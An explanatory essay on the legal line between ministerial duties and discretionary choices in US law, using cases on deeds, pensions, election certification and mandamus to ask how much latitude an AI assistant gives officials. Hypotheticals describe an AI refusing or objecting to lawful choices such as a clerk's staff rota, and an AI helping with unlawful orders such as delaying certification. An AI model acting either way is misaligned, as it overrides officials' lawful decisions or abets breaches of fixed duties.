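# Ministerial and discretionary acts, and how much latitude an AI should give officials

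## Duties, choices and the official's assistant

Public law, which governs what officials and government bodies may do, sorts official acts into two kinds. A ministerial duty is an act that the law prescribes so definitely that the official has no judgment to exercise about whether or how to do it. A discretionary choice is a decision that the law leaves to an official's judgment, within legal limits. For example, a county clerk in the United States must record a deed that someone submits if the seller has signed it and acknowledged it before a notary. The clerk usually decides how many people receive deeds at the counter and whether it stays open over lunch.

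Under the Texas Property Code's *Duty of Recorder*, a clerk "shall" correctly record any instrument, such as a deed or mortgage, that meets the legal requirements. The clerk must also give a receipt for it, keep the indexes, and record instruments on the same property in the order they are filed. A clerk who fails to do this is liable for damages, along with the sureties on the clerk's bond, and risks a civil penalty. Because the clerk has "a reasonable time" to record, the law allows a little discretion over when to record a qualifying instrument, but none over whether to record it.

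The Florida Attorney General, advising a clerk on the state's recording duty, wrote that Florida courts generally see the clerk as acting in a "purely ministerial capacity", with no discretion to judge whether a document is sufficient. A Florida clerk must record a properly executed deed even if he finds its description unintelligible. The clerk in Lake County, Florida, tells the public that the office cannot refuse a properly prepared document even if it may be fraudulent.

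Recording a deed puts it where other people can find it but does not make it valid, and a court can decide later who owns the land. A clerk who turned away suspicious deeds would in effect be settling ownership disputes without a hearing. In *Turrentine v. Lasane* (1965), a woman had sued to make a clerk record some affidavits about an inheritance. The Texas court was deciding only whether the clerk had a duty to record them, not who the heirs were. It treated her motive as irrelevant, along with the question of whether the papers would achieve what she wanted.

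A legislature can draw the line between ministerial and discretionary acts somewhere else. The South Carolina Legislature let clerks refuse a document that they reasonably believe to be materially false or fraudulent, at least in the 2018 text of its law. So accepting a deed is a fixed duty in Florida and partly a matter of judgment in South Carolina because the statutes differ.

The word "ministerial" here keeps the older sense of a minister as a servant and does not refer to government ministers. The clerk who records a deed serves the law by carrying out a decision the legislature made.

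### Who decides and who checks

An office is a legally defined role with powers and duties, and the officeholder is the person who occupies it for a time. When a clerk loses an election, the duty to record deeds passes to the next clerk. A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted. An agency is a government body, such as the Social Security Administration, that carries out statutes in some field. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official act was lawful. Deference means accepting another's decision because it was theirs to make, even if one would have decided otherwise. For example, a judge who would have assigned four people to the counter lets a clerk's decision to assign two stand.

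American lawyers usually trace the division between duties and choices to the Supreme Court's 1803 decision in *Marbury v. Madison*. The division lets courts enforce the law without governing. A judge who orders a clerk to record a deed imposes no preference of her own, because the legislature has already decided that the deed must be recorded. The division also leaves elected officials free to govern while keeping them subject to the law. If voters elect a clerk who promised shorter queues, the clerk, not a judge, decides how to staff the office.

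Most offices combine ministerial duties with discretionary choices because either kind alone would cause problems. If recording deeds were discretionary, a clerk could refuse those of people who had campaigned against her, and no court would have a clear ground to intervene. If staffing were ministerial, the legislature would have to write the staff schedule for every counter in the state. Even discretionary choices have legal limits, though. A clerk who closed the counter only on the days when a rival's lawyer came to file would be using a real power for a purpose unrelated to running the office.

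### When the assistant is an AI system

Suppose the clerk's assistant is an AI system that drafts letters, enters records and draws up schedules. The law requires some of the instructions a person gives it, permits others and forbids the rest, but they can all look much alike.

"Record the deeds that came in this morning" is an instruction to do what the law already requires. "Put two people at the counter on Fridays" is a choice the clerk may make, even if the queue data suggest three. "Enter the bank's mortgage ahead of the lien that arrived an hour earlier on the same house" is forbidden in Texas, where the order of filing governs. A Florida clerk has no power to order "Refuse this deed, it looks forged", though it sounds like the most responsible of the four instructions. Under the South Carolina text, a clerk with reasonable grounds does have that power. A system that sorted instructions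 by how sensible they seemed would wrongly accept the refusal in Florida, and might also object to the Friday staffing, which is the clerk's decision.

Latitude is the range of officeholder choices that an AI system carries out without objecting or refusing. A system that gives too much latitude would help an official process a mortgage ahead of its turn. One that gives too little would object to a staff rota because it considers two people too few, substituting its own judgment for that of the person the law put in charge.

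Human assistants have always received doubtful instructions too, and government has relied on some of them to refuse. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, explains why federal employees sometimes do. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute them if they go along, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, face none of these pressures by default. The scholars expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, agents will be optimized to obey their principals, which in the executive branch ultimately means the president. They add that agents may act too fast for a court to intervene beforehand, which would leave injured people to seek a remedy afterwards.

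Speed matters here because courts usually enforce the distinction between duties and choices after somebody has sued. If the act is over before anyone can sue, more depends on what happens inside the office.

Still, this argument is about defaults, which designers can change. Law-following AI, a proposal for agents that serve a principal but refuse to break a defined body of law, would deliberately change this one. Less resistance is also not always bad, since staff who can stall unlawful orders can also stall lawful orders they dislike. Lawfare's contributors accept that reasonable people differ over how much bureaucratic friction is a proper check, and they see real benefits in a president who can carry out a policy agenda. They want forethought about which friction to keep.

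### Carrying out, advising, deciding

An AI system can play three roles in an official's decision. It can carry out a choice the official has made, as when a clerk decides that two people should work on Fridays and the system writes and sends out the rota. It can advise, as when it studies the queues and recommends three people, and the clerk decides. Or it can make the choice itself, setting the rota every week without anyone reviewing it.

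The question of how much latitude to give officials arises mainly when the system carries out their choices, since only then does it face an instruction it could obey or refuse. When the system advises, the concern is whether the official exercised any judgment or simply signed off on the advice. When the system itself decides, the first question is whether the statute allows a machine to hold the power at all.

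These roles describe tasks, not products, so a system can go from advising to deciding without any change to its code. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) starts from an older observation that civil servants cede discretion to IT systems, and adds that AI also influences how they use the discretion they have left. Some officials trust AI output indiscriminately, which researchers call automation bias, and a system that converses in ordinary language is more likely to sway them.

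*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that AI redistributes discretion across institutional levels, professional roles and dealings with citizens, and can sometimes increase discretion and accountability together. The claim is theoretical, and the paper calls for empirical cases to test it. Redistribution could happen in a clerk's office, for example, if a vendor sets the target waiting time in the scheduling software. Part of the staffing decision would then move to the vendor, even if the clerk didn't notice.

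### What governments use now

The best public record of AI use in the US federal government is an inventory released on 14 April 2026 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. It lists 3,611 uses for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The count excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still in pilot or earlier.

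The total's growth rate is harder to establish. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105% in a year and Brookings reports 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. Some of the growth also comes from fuller reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman gave this as the reason the agency's count went from 18 uses to 425.

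Some of the listed tools come close to carrying out an officeholder's choice. FedScoop reported that two at the Administration for Children and Families look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested using AI more widely to keep agencies' work consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". An elected president is entitled to want that, but a tool can check perfectly whether a grant complies with an executive order without ever checking whether the order complies with the statute that created the grant.

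There is less evidence on AI agents themselves, and most of it comes from people who sell them. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15% of federal technology executives said they had already deployed agentic AI and another 53% said they were exploring or piloting it. The survey was sponsored by ServiceNow, a software company that sells AI agents. The Internal Revenue Service uses agents from another vendor, Salesforce, to process requests in several of its offices, and a Salesforce executive said the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions. County offices have begun more modestly. According to Parsippany Focus' *Morris County Clerk Launches Resident-Facing Artificial Intelligence Virtual Assistant*, the clerk of Morris County, New Jersey, has launched an assistant that answers residents' questions about passports, property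 records and elections. The functions the office announced do not include recording deeds.

Federal policy separates advice from decision with a "principal basis" test. An OMB memorandum of April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to a job. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, interpreted the test in an August 2026 memo, *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*. It said the output generally is not a principal basis if an appropriate official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic of the decision and then adopts the AI-assisted work. OPM added that human oversight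 alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category. On that reading, uses that support the evaluation of job applicants probably escape the extra scrutiny, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported.

Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, also told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all. The inventory gives their criticism some support. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including tools that help triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis of a decision.

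OPM's reading is defensible if the review really happens, which requires staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported in October that an IT official at the Agriculture Department had called the department's own position "untenable". One official's remark is weak evidence about the government as a whole. But where nobody has time to look at the supporting data, a system that an agency adopted to advise is in practice making the decision.

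## How to tell a fixed duty from a choice

American courts worked out much of the method for sorting duties from choices in three early cases. In each, the head of a federal department refused a private person's request, and that person asked for mandamus, a court order commanding an official to perform a duty the law requires. Courts do not use mandamus to make an official's choices for him, so the judges had to decide whether the act he had refused to perform was a duty or a choice.

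### Three refusals

*Marbury v. Madison* (1803) was a dispute over an undelivered commission, the document that proves an appointment. President John Adams had appointed William Marbury as a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia, a post Congress had created with a five-year term. Adams signed the commission and the Secretary of State put the seal of the United States on it, but nobody delivered it, and the next Secretary of State, James Madison, kept it.

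Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, examined each step of the process. The President could choose whether to nominate Marbury and, with the Senate's consent, whether to appoint him. That choice ended when Adams signed the commission. The Secretary of State then had to seal and record it. Marshall called this course "accurately marked out by law," and no president could vary it.

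No statute mentioned delivering the commission. Marshall derived that duty from Marbury's right to the office, which a president could not take back during his five-year term. He added that if the law had let presidents dismiss justices of the peace at will, the executive could have stopped the commission before it left the building. Delivering a commission can therefore be a duty or a choice, depending on whether the law lets the president dismiss the officeholder at will.

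Marshall looked to "the nature of the thing to be done", not the official's rank. When a Secretary of State conducts foreign policy, he carries out the President's will, and no court may examine how he does it. When he records a grant of land, the law binds him as it would a lesser official. Marbury still lost, because the Court held that the Constitution did not allow Congress to give it the power to issue the order in a case that began in the Supreme Court.

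The Court enforced such a duty against a department head in *Kendall v. United States ex rel. Stokes* (1838). A firm of mail contractors claimed extra pay, which one Postmaster General had allowed and his successor, Amos Kendall, had taken back. Congress told the Solicitor of the Treasury to decide what was fair, and the Postmaster General to credit the contractors with whatever sum the Solicitor decided on. The Solicitor awarded them $161,563.89. Kendall credited $122,101.46 and refused the rest because he thought the Solicitor had gone beyond the questions Congress had given him.

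The Solicitor had to use judgment in this dispute, weighing the evidence and deciding what was equitable. Kendall only had to make an entry in an account, which the U.S. Supreme Court called "a precise, definite act, purely ministerial". The statute required him to give the credit, not to find the money. His lawyers argued that he answered to the President alone, since the Constitution charges the President with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. The Court replied that a duty to see the laws executed cannot include a power to forbid their execution.

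Two years later, in *Decatur v. Paulding* (1840), the claimant, Susan Decatur, lost. She was the widow of a famous naval officer. On 3 March 1837 Congress passed both a general law giving pensions to naval widows and a resolution giving a pension to her. The Attorney General advised that she could have either but not both. She took the general pension under protest. When a new Secretary of the Navy, James Paulding, declined to reopen the matter, she sued for the other pension, about $18,600.

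Chief Justice Roger Taney listed what Paulding would have had to decide before he could pay her. Should he revisit his predecessor's ruling? Had Congress given her one pension or two? Did "half-pay" mean half of an officer's basic pay, or half of his allowances as well? Could the pension fund meet every claim on it, and if not, who should receive less? The U.S. Supreme Court held that an act requiring so much judgment was not ministerial. It declined to decide whether Paulding had read the resolution correctly.

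Mrs. Decatur's claim resembled the mail contractors' because Congress had directed that each be paid. But the Solicitor had settled every question about the contractors' claim before it reached Kendall, while the questions about her pension were still open. In the majority's view, Congress had left those questions to the Secretary.

### When the statute needs interpreting first

Paulding had to interpret two enactments, but the need to interpret a law doesn't by itself make a duty discretionary. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *Roberts v. United States* (1900), where the Treasurer of the United States had refused to pay interest due on some certificates. The Court reasoned that every official has to read a statute to learn what it requires, so if reading counted as discretion, an official could defeat any lawsuit on that ground.

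A duty can be fixed even when the statute is badly drafted or the parties disagree about what it means. In *Work v. United States ex Rel. Lynn* (1924), a case about quarterly payments to members of the Osage Tribe, the U.S. Supreme Court found the statute loosely framed but still thought it plain that an incompetent member's money had to go to his legal guardian. In *Lane v. Hoglund* (1917), the parties disagreed about the statute's meaning, but the Court, in an opinion by Justice Willis Van Devanter, upheld an order against the Secretary of the Interior because the duty was plain.

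Sometimes, though, a legislature leaves an official to interpret a statute as well as carry it out. During the First World War the government asked people to produce manganese, and the Armistice destroyed the market for it. Congress then let the Secretary of the Interior compensate producers for losses he found it "just and equitable" to cover. Logan Rives claimed $55,204.15 and received $23,047.36. The Secretary refused, among other items, $9,600 that Rives had paid to get out of a contract to buy manganese land. The statute covered money spent "for or upon property", which the Secretary took to mean buildings and equipment on the land and not the land itself.

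In *Work v. Rives* (1925), Chief Justice William Howard Taft did not ask whether this was the best reading, because Congress had made the Secretary's decision "conclusive and final" and had barred claimants from going to court. Taft reasoned that Congress was offering a gift and wanted the Secretary to decide what the statute's words covered. Under a statute like that, no court can use mandamus to correct an official's interpretation, even one it believes is wrong. Taft put Kendall's case at one end of a range and Mrs. Decatur's at the other. Between them, he said, the extent of the discretion depends on the particular statute and what Congress meant by it.

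The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wilbur v. United States ex rel. Kadrie* (1930) is a harder case because no clause in the statute made the Secretary of the Interior's reading final. The statute, passed in 1889, set up a fund from the sale of Chippewa land in Minnesota, with yearly payments to the Chippewa. Sarah Kadrie, whose mother was Chippewa, had nine children and had left the tribe after marrying. In 1919 the Secretary accepted his solicitor's advice that all descendants of the original members had a share. In 1927 a later Secretary, advised by a different solicitor, decided that only members of the tribe did and removed her children from the rolls.

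The Court held that the second Secretary could reverse the first, because the powers of an office are "impersonal" and do not change with the person who holds it. The justices agreed that his decision raised two questions of law, whether the fund belonged to the tribe and whether a claimant had to be a member, but the statutes did not plainly answer them. The Court also held that a court can compel performance when a duty is "so plainly prescribed as to be free from doubt", and not when the duty depends on a doubtful reading of the law.

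*Kadrie* treats interpretation almost as a kind of discretion, but only for the purpose of issuing this one order. The Secretary still had to pay the people entitled to the money "and no others". He was not free to pay the children just because he felt sorry for them, or to drop them because he disliked their father. He had to find out who was entitled, and he could get it wrong. Taney had conceded as much in Mrs. Decatur's case. He wrote that if her claim had come up in a suit where the Court had jurisdiction to interpret the pension law, the justices would not have been bound by that Secretary's interpretation.

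Courts differ in how they treat doubt about the law. Michigan Courts' *Mandamus*, a chapter of guidance for the state's judges, defines a clear legal duty as one that follows from undisputed facts "regardless of the difficulty of the legal question". A Michigan judge may therefore have to resolve a hard legal question and then order the official to act on the answer. Under *Kadrie*, a federal judge who found the question hard enough would deny mandamus, even though the official might still have a duty to act.

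### A duty to decide, with freedom over what

Many official acts involve both a fixed duty and a choice. The Michigan guidance gives the example of a prisoner named Braddock, who was entitled to a parole board vote on his release, though the board had discretion over whether to grant it. The state's Court of Appeals ordered a new vote in 2024 without telling the board how to vote. Taft described a similar class of federal cases, in which the person suing asks only that an official decide "one way or the other".

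An official can also have a fixed task and some freedom over how to do it. Michigan's state canvassers must investigate the signatures on petitions, but they may choose how. Once a petition has enough valid signatures, their discretion ends. Michigan courts ruled against Detroit officials who kept a proposal off the ballot because of its content, which the law gave them no authority to judge.

A single statute can impose a fixed duty in one clause and allow a choice in another. The mining law in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States ex Rel. McLennan v. Wilbur* (1931) commanded the Secretary of the Interior to do some things but only "authorized" him to grant permits to look for oil. The justices took the difference in wording to be deliberate.

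One official's choice can also become another official's duty. In *Dunlap v. Black* (1888), Justice Joseph Bradley considered several veterans' claims for higher pensions. Courts would not tell the Commissioner of Pensions how to decide such claims, but they could make him obey once his superior, the Secretary of the Interior, had ruled for a veteran. An assistant, human or machine, who types up the county clerk's Friday rota is likewise bound by the clerk's decision.

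### What "discretion" means

These cases are hard partly because judges use the word "discretion" for several situations. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, separated them in "The Model of Rules" (1967). Suppose a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because he must judge who they are. A baseball umpire has discretion in another weak sense if nobody can overrule his call on whether the ball or the runner reached the base first. The sergeant and the umpire can both still judge wrongly. If the lieutenant instead says to take any five men, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because the order gives him no standard for picking them. People may still criticize his choice as stupid or malicious, but they cannot say he picked the wrong five under the order.

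On this scheme, the Secretary who turned down Rives was mostly in the umpire's position, because he had a text to apply and the final say on what it meant. The Secretary in *Kadrie* had to exercise judgment about a doubtful statute, and a court would not correct him by mandamus. Neither had strong discretion over the meaning of the words, whereas a county clerk usually has strong discretion over how many people to put at the counter.

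This difference affects how much latitude an AI system should give officials. A system that objects to the Friday rota on legal grounds is mistaken, because no standard determines the right number. But if it doubts the Secretary's reading of the manganese law, it may well be right about the text. It would then need another reason to go along with him, such as that Congress gave him the decision.

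The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote the essay "Discretion" at Harvard in 1956, and the *Harvard Law Review* published it in 2013. The essay places discretion somewhere between acting on a whim and applying a rule whose meaning is obvious. A person exercising discretion cannot show that one answer is uniquely correct, often because she does not know enough about the facts or because her aims are not fully settled. She still has to reach her answer by reasoning she could defend to others. A clerk who closes the counter to spite a rival's lawyer is making a choice, but in Hart's terms it is nearer to whim than to discretion.

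Hart thought that people who interpret unclear rules often exercise discretion without admitting it, but Dworkin thought the law usually supplies an answer even when competent lawyers dispute what it is. On Dworkin's view, one of the two solicitors in *Kadrie* was wrong, while on Hart's, the 1889 statute may have given no answer about Sarah Kadrie's children. The disagreement matters in doubtful cases, because an assistant can be right that an official has misread the law only if the law supplies an answer. It doesn't affect clear cases, such as a deed that meets every requirement for recording, or a staff rota.

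### Is the difference only one of degree?

Critics have doubted the classification almost from the start. In Mrs. Decatur's case, Justice John Catron wrote that nobody could lay down a sensible distinction that fitted every case. He feared that "mere verbal distinctions" would leave the courts with almost unlimited discretion of their own. A California court observed in *Ham v. Los Angeles County* (1920) that even driving a nail leaves some discretion about how to do it. If every act involves some judgment, a "ministerial" act can only be one that involves little.

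The more damaging charge is that judges first decide whether they want to interfere and then pick the label to match. *Decatur* gives this some support. Justice John McLean, with Justice Joseph Story agreeing, read the same resolution as the majority and found it "directory and imperative", with no room for discretion. He still voted against Mrs. Decatur, on the ground that she had already received her pension. Taney warned that judicial interference would throw the pension system into "the greatest confusion and disorder". Avoiding such disorder is a good reason for a court to want to stay out of pensions, but it is weak evidence of what Congress had told the Secretary to do.

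In *Decatur*, Taney counted the amount of the half-pay among the things the Secretary would have to work out. Eight years later, in *Brashear v. Mason* (1848), Justice Samuel Nelson described *Decatur* as a case in which nobody disputed the amount. If an act can keep the label "discretionary" when the facts that made it so are left out, those facts may not have mattered much to the classification.

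A decent reply to the first charge is to count lawful results instead of measuring how much thought an act requires. In a case summarized in New York Appellate Digest's *Criteria for Mandamus to Compel Explained (Not Met Here)* (2015), a New York appeals court said that discretionary judgment can typically produce "different acceptable results", while a ministerial act has "a compulsory result". A benefit calculation that takes all afternoon is still ministerial if it has one correct total. Choosing whether to open at eight or nine takes no thought, but it is discretionary if both times are lawful. Driving a nail is ministerial in this sense if the law requires the nail to be driven, even if the official can choose how to hold the hammer.

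But applying the test takes judgment. The New York court used it to reject a claim about whether community college employees could still be promoted into county jobs. The court called this a matter of discretion, even though the answer depended on the terms of an agreement between the county and the college, which sounds more like a question of interpretation than a choice between acceptable results.

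The answer also depends a good deal on how one describes the act. The same act can sound like a command when described as "pay Mrs. Decatur" and like a job requiring judgment when described as "settle claims on the navy pension fund." The sensible remedy is to choose the description before anyone knows who will win, by finding the verb in the statute, the facts that trigger it and the person who has to establish those facts. In Kendall's case the verb was "credit" and the triggering fact was the Solicitor's award, which the Solicitor alone determined.

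On the second charge, the label constrains judges somewhat, since it sometimes produces results that nobody would choose for their own sake. Braddock got a vote but not his freedom, and a Florida clerk has to record a deed that looks forged. The label is least reliable in cases like *Decatur* and *Kadrie*, where the statute is unclear about both the answer and who should give it. A legislature, or the voters, can remove much of the doubt by choosing the label in advance. Michigan's voters did so in 2022, when they amended the state constitution to make the certification of elections a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty".

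### Certifying an election

After an election in the United States, local officials report the count from each precinct. A county board checks the returns, adds them up and certifies the totals by signing a statement of them. State law typically provides that the board "shall" certify by a certain date. The board may have to exercise judgment earlier, for instance over how to trace a missing tally sheet. But once the tracing and adding are done, there is only one lawful total, and the board must certify it.

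In June 2022 the three county commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines, though they did not point to a particular error in the count. New Mexico law lets a county board send defective returns back to precinct officials for correction, but not reject an election because it doubts the equipment. The Secretary of State asked the state Supreme Court for mandamus, and the court ordered the commissioners to certify. Two of them did. The third, Couy Griffin, voted no again and said his vote was based on gut feeling, not evidence.

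The legal answer would have been the same if Griffin had had some evidence for his vote, as a 2024 Georgia case shows. Julie Adams, a member of the Fulton County election board, had abstained from certifying a primary and asked a court to declare that her duties were discretionary. She argued that she could not vouch for results without seeing more of the records behind them. Judge Robert McBurney agreed that she was entitled to look at election records, but he ruled that no board member may refuse to certify, or abstain, "under any circumstance", and that a delay in getting the records is no excuse.

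The strongest point against Adams was that Georgia's legislature had already addressed fraud. Its statute requires a board that discovers error or fraud to compute and certify the votes anyway, and to report the facts to the district attorney. Suspicion therefore adds a duty to report without removing the duty to certify.

In 2024, Georgia's State Election Board tried to change the duty to certify election results with a rule that defined certifying as attesting "after reasonable inquiry" that the results were complete and accurate. The rule would have given each county board member an argument for refusing to certify until she was satisfied. The Georgia Supreme Court struck it down in June 2025 because the State Election Board had no authority to make it. The legislature, not an agency, decides whether certification is a duty or a choice.

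An official who believes an election was crooked can still truthfully sign the certificate, odd as that seems, because it states what the returns add up to. It does not declare that every voter was eligible or that nobody cheated, just as a clerk who records a deed does not vouch for it. Refusing to sign would also do little to expose the fraud. A county board has no trial procedure for testing one side's witnesses against the other's, but a judge hearing an election contest, a lawsuit over who really won, does. In Georgia the time limit for bringing that lawsuit runs from certification, so a board that refuses to certify delays the proceeding in which someone could prove the fraud, and in the meantime cancels the votes of everyone in the county because of its own suspicion.

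The proper way to pursue a suspicion about an election depends on what the suspicion is. If the numbers do not match, the board can go back to the precinct officials or, where the law allows, order a recount. Evidence of a crime should go to a prosecutor. A candidate who thinks illegal votes changed the result can take the evidence to court. A board member can also state her doubts about the election publicly, and have them recorded in the minutes, while voting to certify the results.

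Suppose a county board uses an AI system to compare returns, and the system finds a precinct that reported more ballots than voters. In Georgia the board has to investigate, and the system can help by drafting questions for the precinct and the report to the district attorney. The chair might then tell the system to write a resolution delaying certification past the deadline until the investigation is finished. That instruction is unlawful, because certifying by the deadline is a fixed duty however strong the evidence is. A system that weighed how suspicious the numbers looked before deciding whether to help would repeat Adams's mistake.

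The same question arises for the Vice President, who, as president of the Senate, presides every four years while Congress counts the electoral votes for President. Before the January 2021 count, some of Donald Trump's advisers argued that Vice President Mike Pence could reject or set aside votes he considered doubtful. Pence refused. In 2022 Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act, which limits the Vice President's role to "solely ministerial duties" and expressly denies the office any power to resolve disputes over electors or their votes.

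The Act assigns any disputes to people other than the Vice President. A candidate can challenge a state's certificate in court before the count. During the count, members of Congress can object on either of two grounds if a fifth of each house signs the objection, and it succeeds only if both houses vote for it. Deciding who won a state may take a great deal of judgment, but the Vice President doesn't make that decision, and so is in roughly the position of Amos Kendall with his account book.

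## How courts compel a duty

An official who has a fixed duty can still refuse to perform it, as Amos Kendall did with the mail contractors' account. A person can then ask a federal court for mandamus, an order that makes the official act. According to *American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (2016), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, she must show that she has a clear right to what she asks for, that the official is violating a clear duty, and that she has no other adequate remedy. The court must dismiss the case if any of these is missing. Even if she shows all three, the court may refuse the order, because mandamus also requires "compelling equitable grounds", meaning that the order would be fair and sensible in the circumstances.

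If a clerk refuses to record a valid deed, the buyer has a clear right to have it recorded and the clerk has a clear duty to record it. The buyer could sue for damages afterwards, but that may not be adequate if someone else records a claim to the house in the meantime. But if the clerk admits the mistake and promises to record the deed that afternoon, a judge may see no need for an order.

Two federal statutes let courts order officials to act. Section 1361 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets federal trial courts hear "any action in the nature of mandamus" to compel a federal officer to perform a duty. Judges still speak of "the writ", although the federal rules abolished it in name and kept the remedy, as a footnote in the D.C. Circuit's *American Hospital Association v. Price* (2017) explains. The second statute, section 706(1) of Title 5, tells courts to "compel agency action unlawfully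 withheld or unreasonably delayed". It is part of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits what people can demand under section 706(1). The Bureau of Land Management had to manage possible wilderness areas in Utah "so as not to impair" their suitability for preservation. Environmental groups argued that it was breaking this duty by allowing off-road vehicles. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that the duty was mandatory but held that the groups could not enforce it under section 706(1). A court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, such as issuing a rule or deciding an application. The duty not to impair the land did not qualify because it set a continuing aim that the Bureau could pursue in many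 ways.

Scalia reasoned that a judge who ordered an agency to comply with a broad aim would have to decide whether it had complied, and would end up managing the agency day to day. One of his examples was a statute that tells the government to run a jazz park in New Orleans in a way that preserves knowledge of jazz. The groups also relied on a Bureau plan that said staff "will" monitor vehicle damage. The Court treated that line as a statement of priorities, and Scalia warned that agencies would write vaguer plans if courts enforced every such line.

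The rule's drawback is that an agency can neglect a broad duty for years while nobody can point to a single act it failed to perform.

### Ordering a decision but not its content

A court can order an official to decide without telling him what to decide. That is why the prisoner Braddock got a vote and not his release. Scalia's example in *Norton* was a statute that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write rules on how telephone networks connect. A court could have ordered the Commission to issue the rules promptly but could not have written them. Similarly, under Minnesota Statutes' *Issuance of Writ, Judicial Discretion Not Controlled* (2014), mandamus may require a lower tribunal to exercise its judgment but "cannot control judicial discretion".

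If the statute sets no deadline, a judge has to work out when slowness amounts to a refusal. The D.C. Circuit uses six considerations, known as the TRAC factors after *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984):

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- Any timetable that Congress has provided helps to define what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
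- The court should consider what more important work the agency would have to put off.
- It should consider who the delay harms, and how badly.
- It can find a delay unreasonable without finding that anyone behaved improperly.

The factors help a court decide whether an agency with no deadline is violating a duty at all. If the agency has a deadline, its duty is already clear, and the factors mostly help the judge decide whether to enforce it.

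### The Yucca Mountain application

The D.C. Circuit's *In re Aiken County* (2013) concerned the Energy Department's application to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the application and to approve or reject it within three years, or four if it explained the delay. The Department applied in June 2008, and the Commission later shut down its review, although it still had some money. South Carolina and Washington, which were storing waste that had nowhere else to go, asked the court for mandamus.

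The court twice held off on issuing an order. In 2011 it warned that it would probably issue one if the Commission missed the deadline, and in August 2012 it paused the case to give Congress time to change the law. Congress did not, and a year later the court ordered the Commission to resume. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, took no position on whether the Commission should approve the site.

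The Commission had $11.1 million left, which was not enough for the whole proceeding, and it expected no more from Congress. Kavanaugh answered that Congress often funds long projects in steps and that an agency may not break a law based on a guess about future budgets. He added that the Commission could not stop because it disliked the policy. A president may decline to follow a statute he believes is unconstitutional until a court issues a final ruling against that view, but he must follow one he merely thinks unwise while there is money to do so.

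Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the order would achieve nothing. The Commission had requested $99.1 million for the last year in which it expected the proceeding to go forward, and it still had 288 disputed points to resolve. It had also dismantled its computer system and reassigned its staff. In Garland's view, the remaining money would pay for unpacking boxes and packing them up again, and courts do not use mandamus to command a useless act. The money paid for more than that, since the Commission's staff completed their safety evaluation in January 2015, but the Commission did not reach the decision that Congress had required.

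Garland also recalled a case in which the court had declined to issue the writ even though an agency had clearly violated a statute by missing its express deadline by eight years. So the lack of a court order does not show that an official is acting lawfully. If a commissioner asks an AI system whether she can ignore a statutory deadline, and the system answers by predicting what a judge would do, it might tell her that she can. That answer would confuse the judge's discretion over the remedy with discretion to miss the deadline, which the commissioner does not have.

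### The Medicare appeals backlog

Courts face a harder problem when an agency has a clear duty but says it cannot perform it. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for disabled people and people aged 65 or older. A hospital that Medicare refuses to pay can appeal through four levels within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). At the third level, an administrative law judge (an official who hears disputes inside an agency) "shall" hold a hearing and decide within 90 days.

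In 2010 HHS fully launched an auditing program, which Congress had required, to recover overpayments from hospitals. Appeals rose from 59,600 in fiscal year 2011 to more than 384,000 in 2013, partly because hospitals contested the auditors' findings. The judges who heard these appeals could decide about 72,000 a year. By July 2014 more than 800,000 were waiting, and some could have taken a decade. The government conceded that 43% of appeals at this level succeeded, so hospitals were probably waiting for a good deal of money they were owed. An Arkansas hospital said the delays made it much harder to replace intensive-care beds and the roof over its surgery department.

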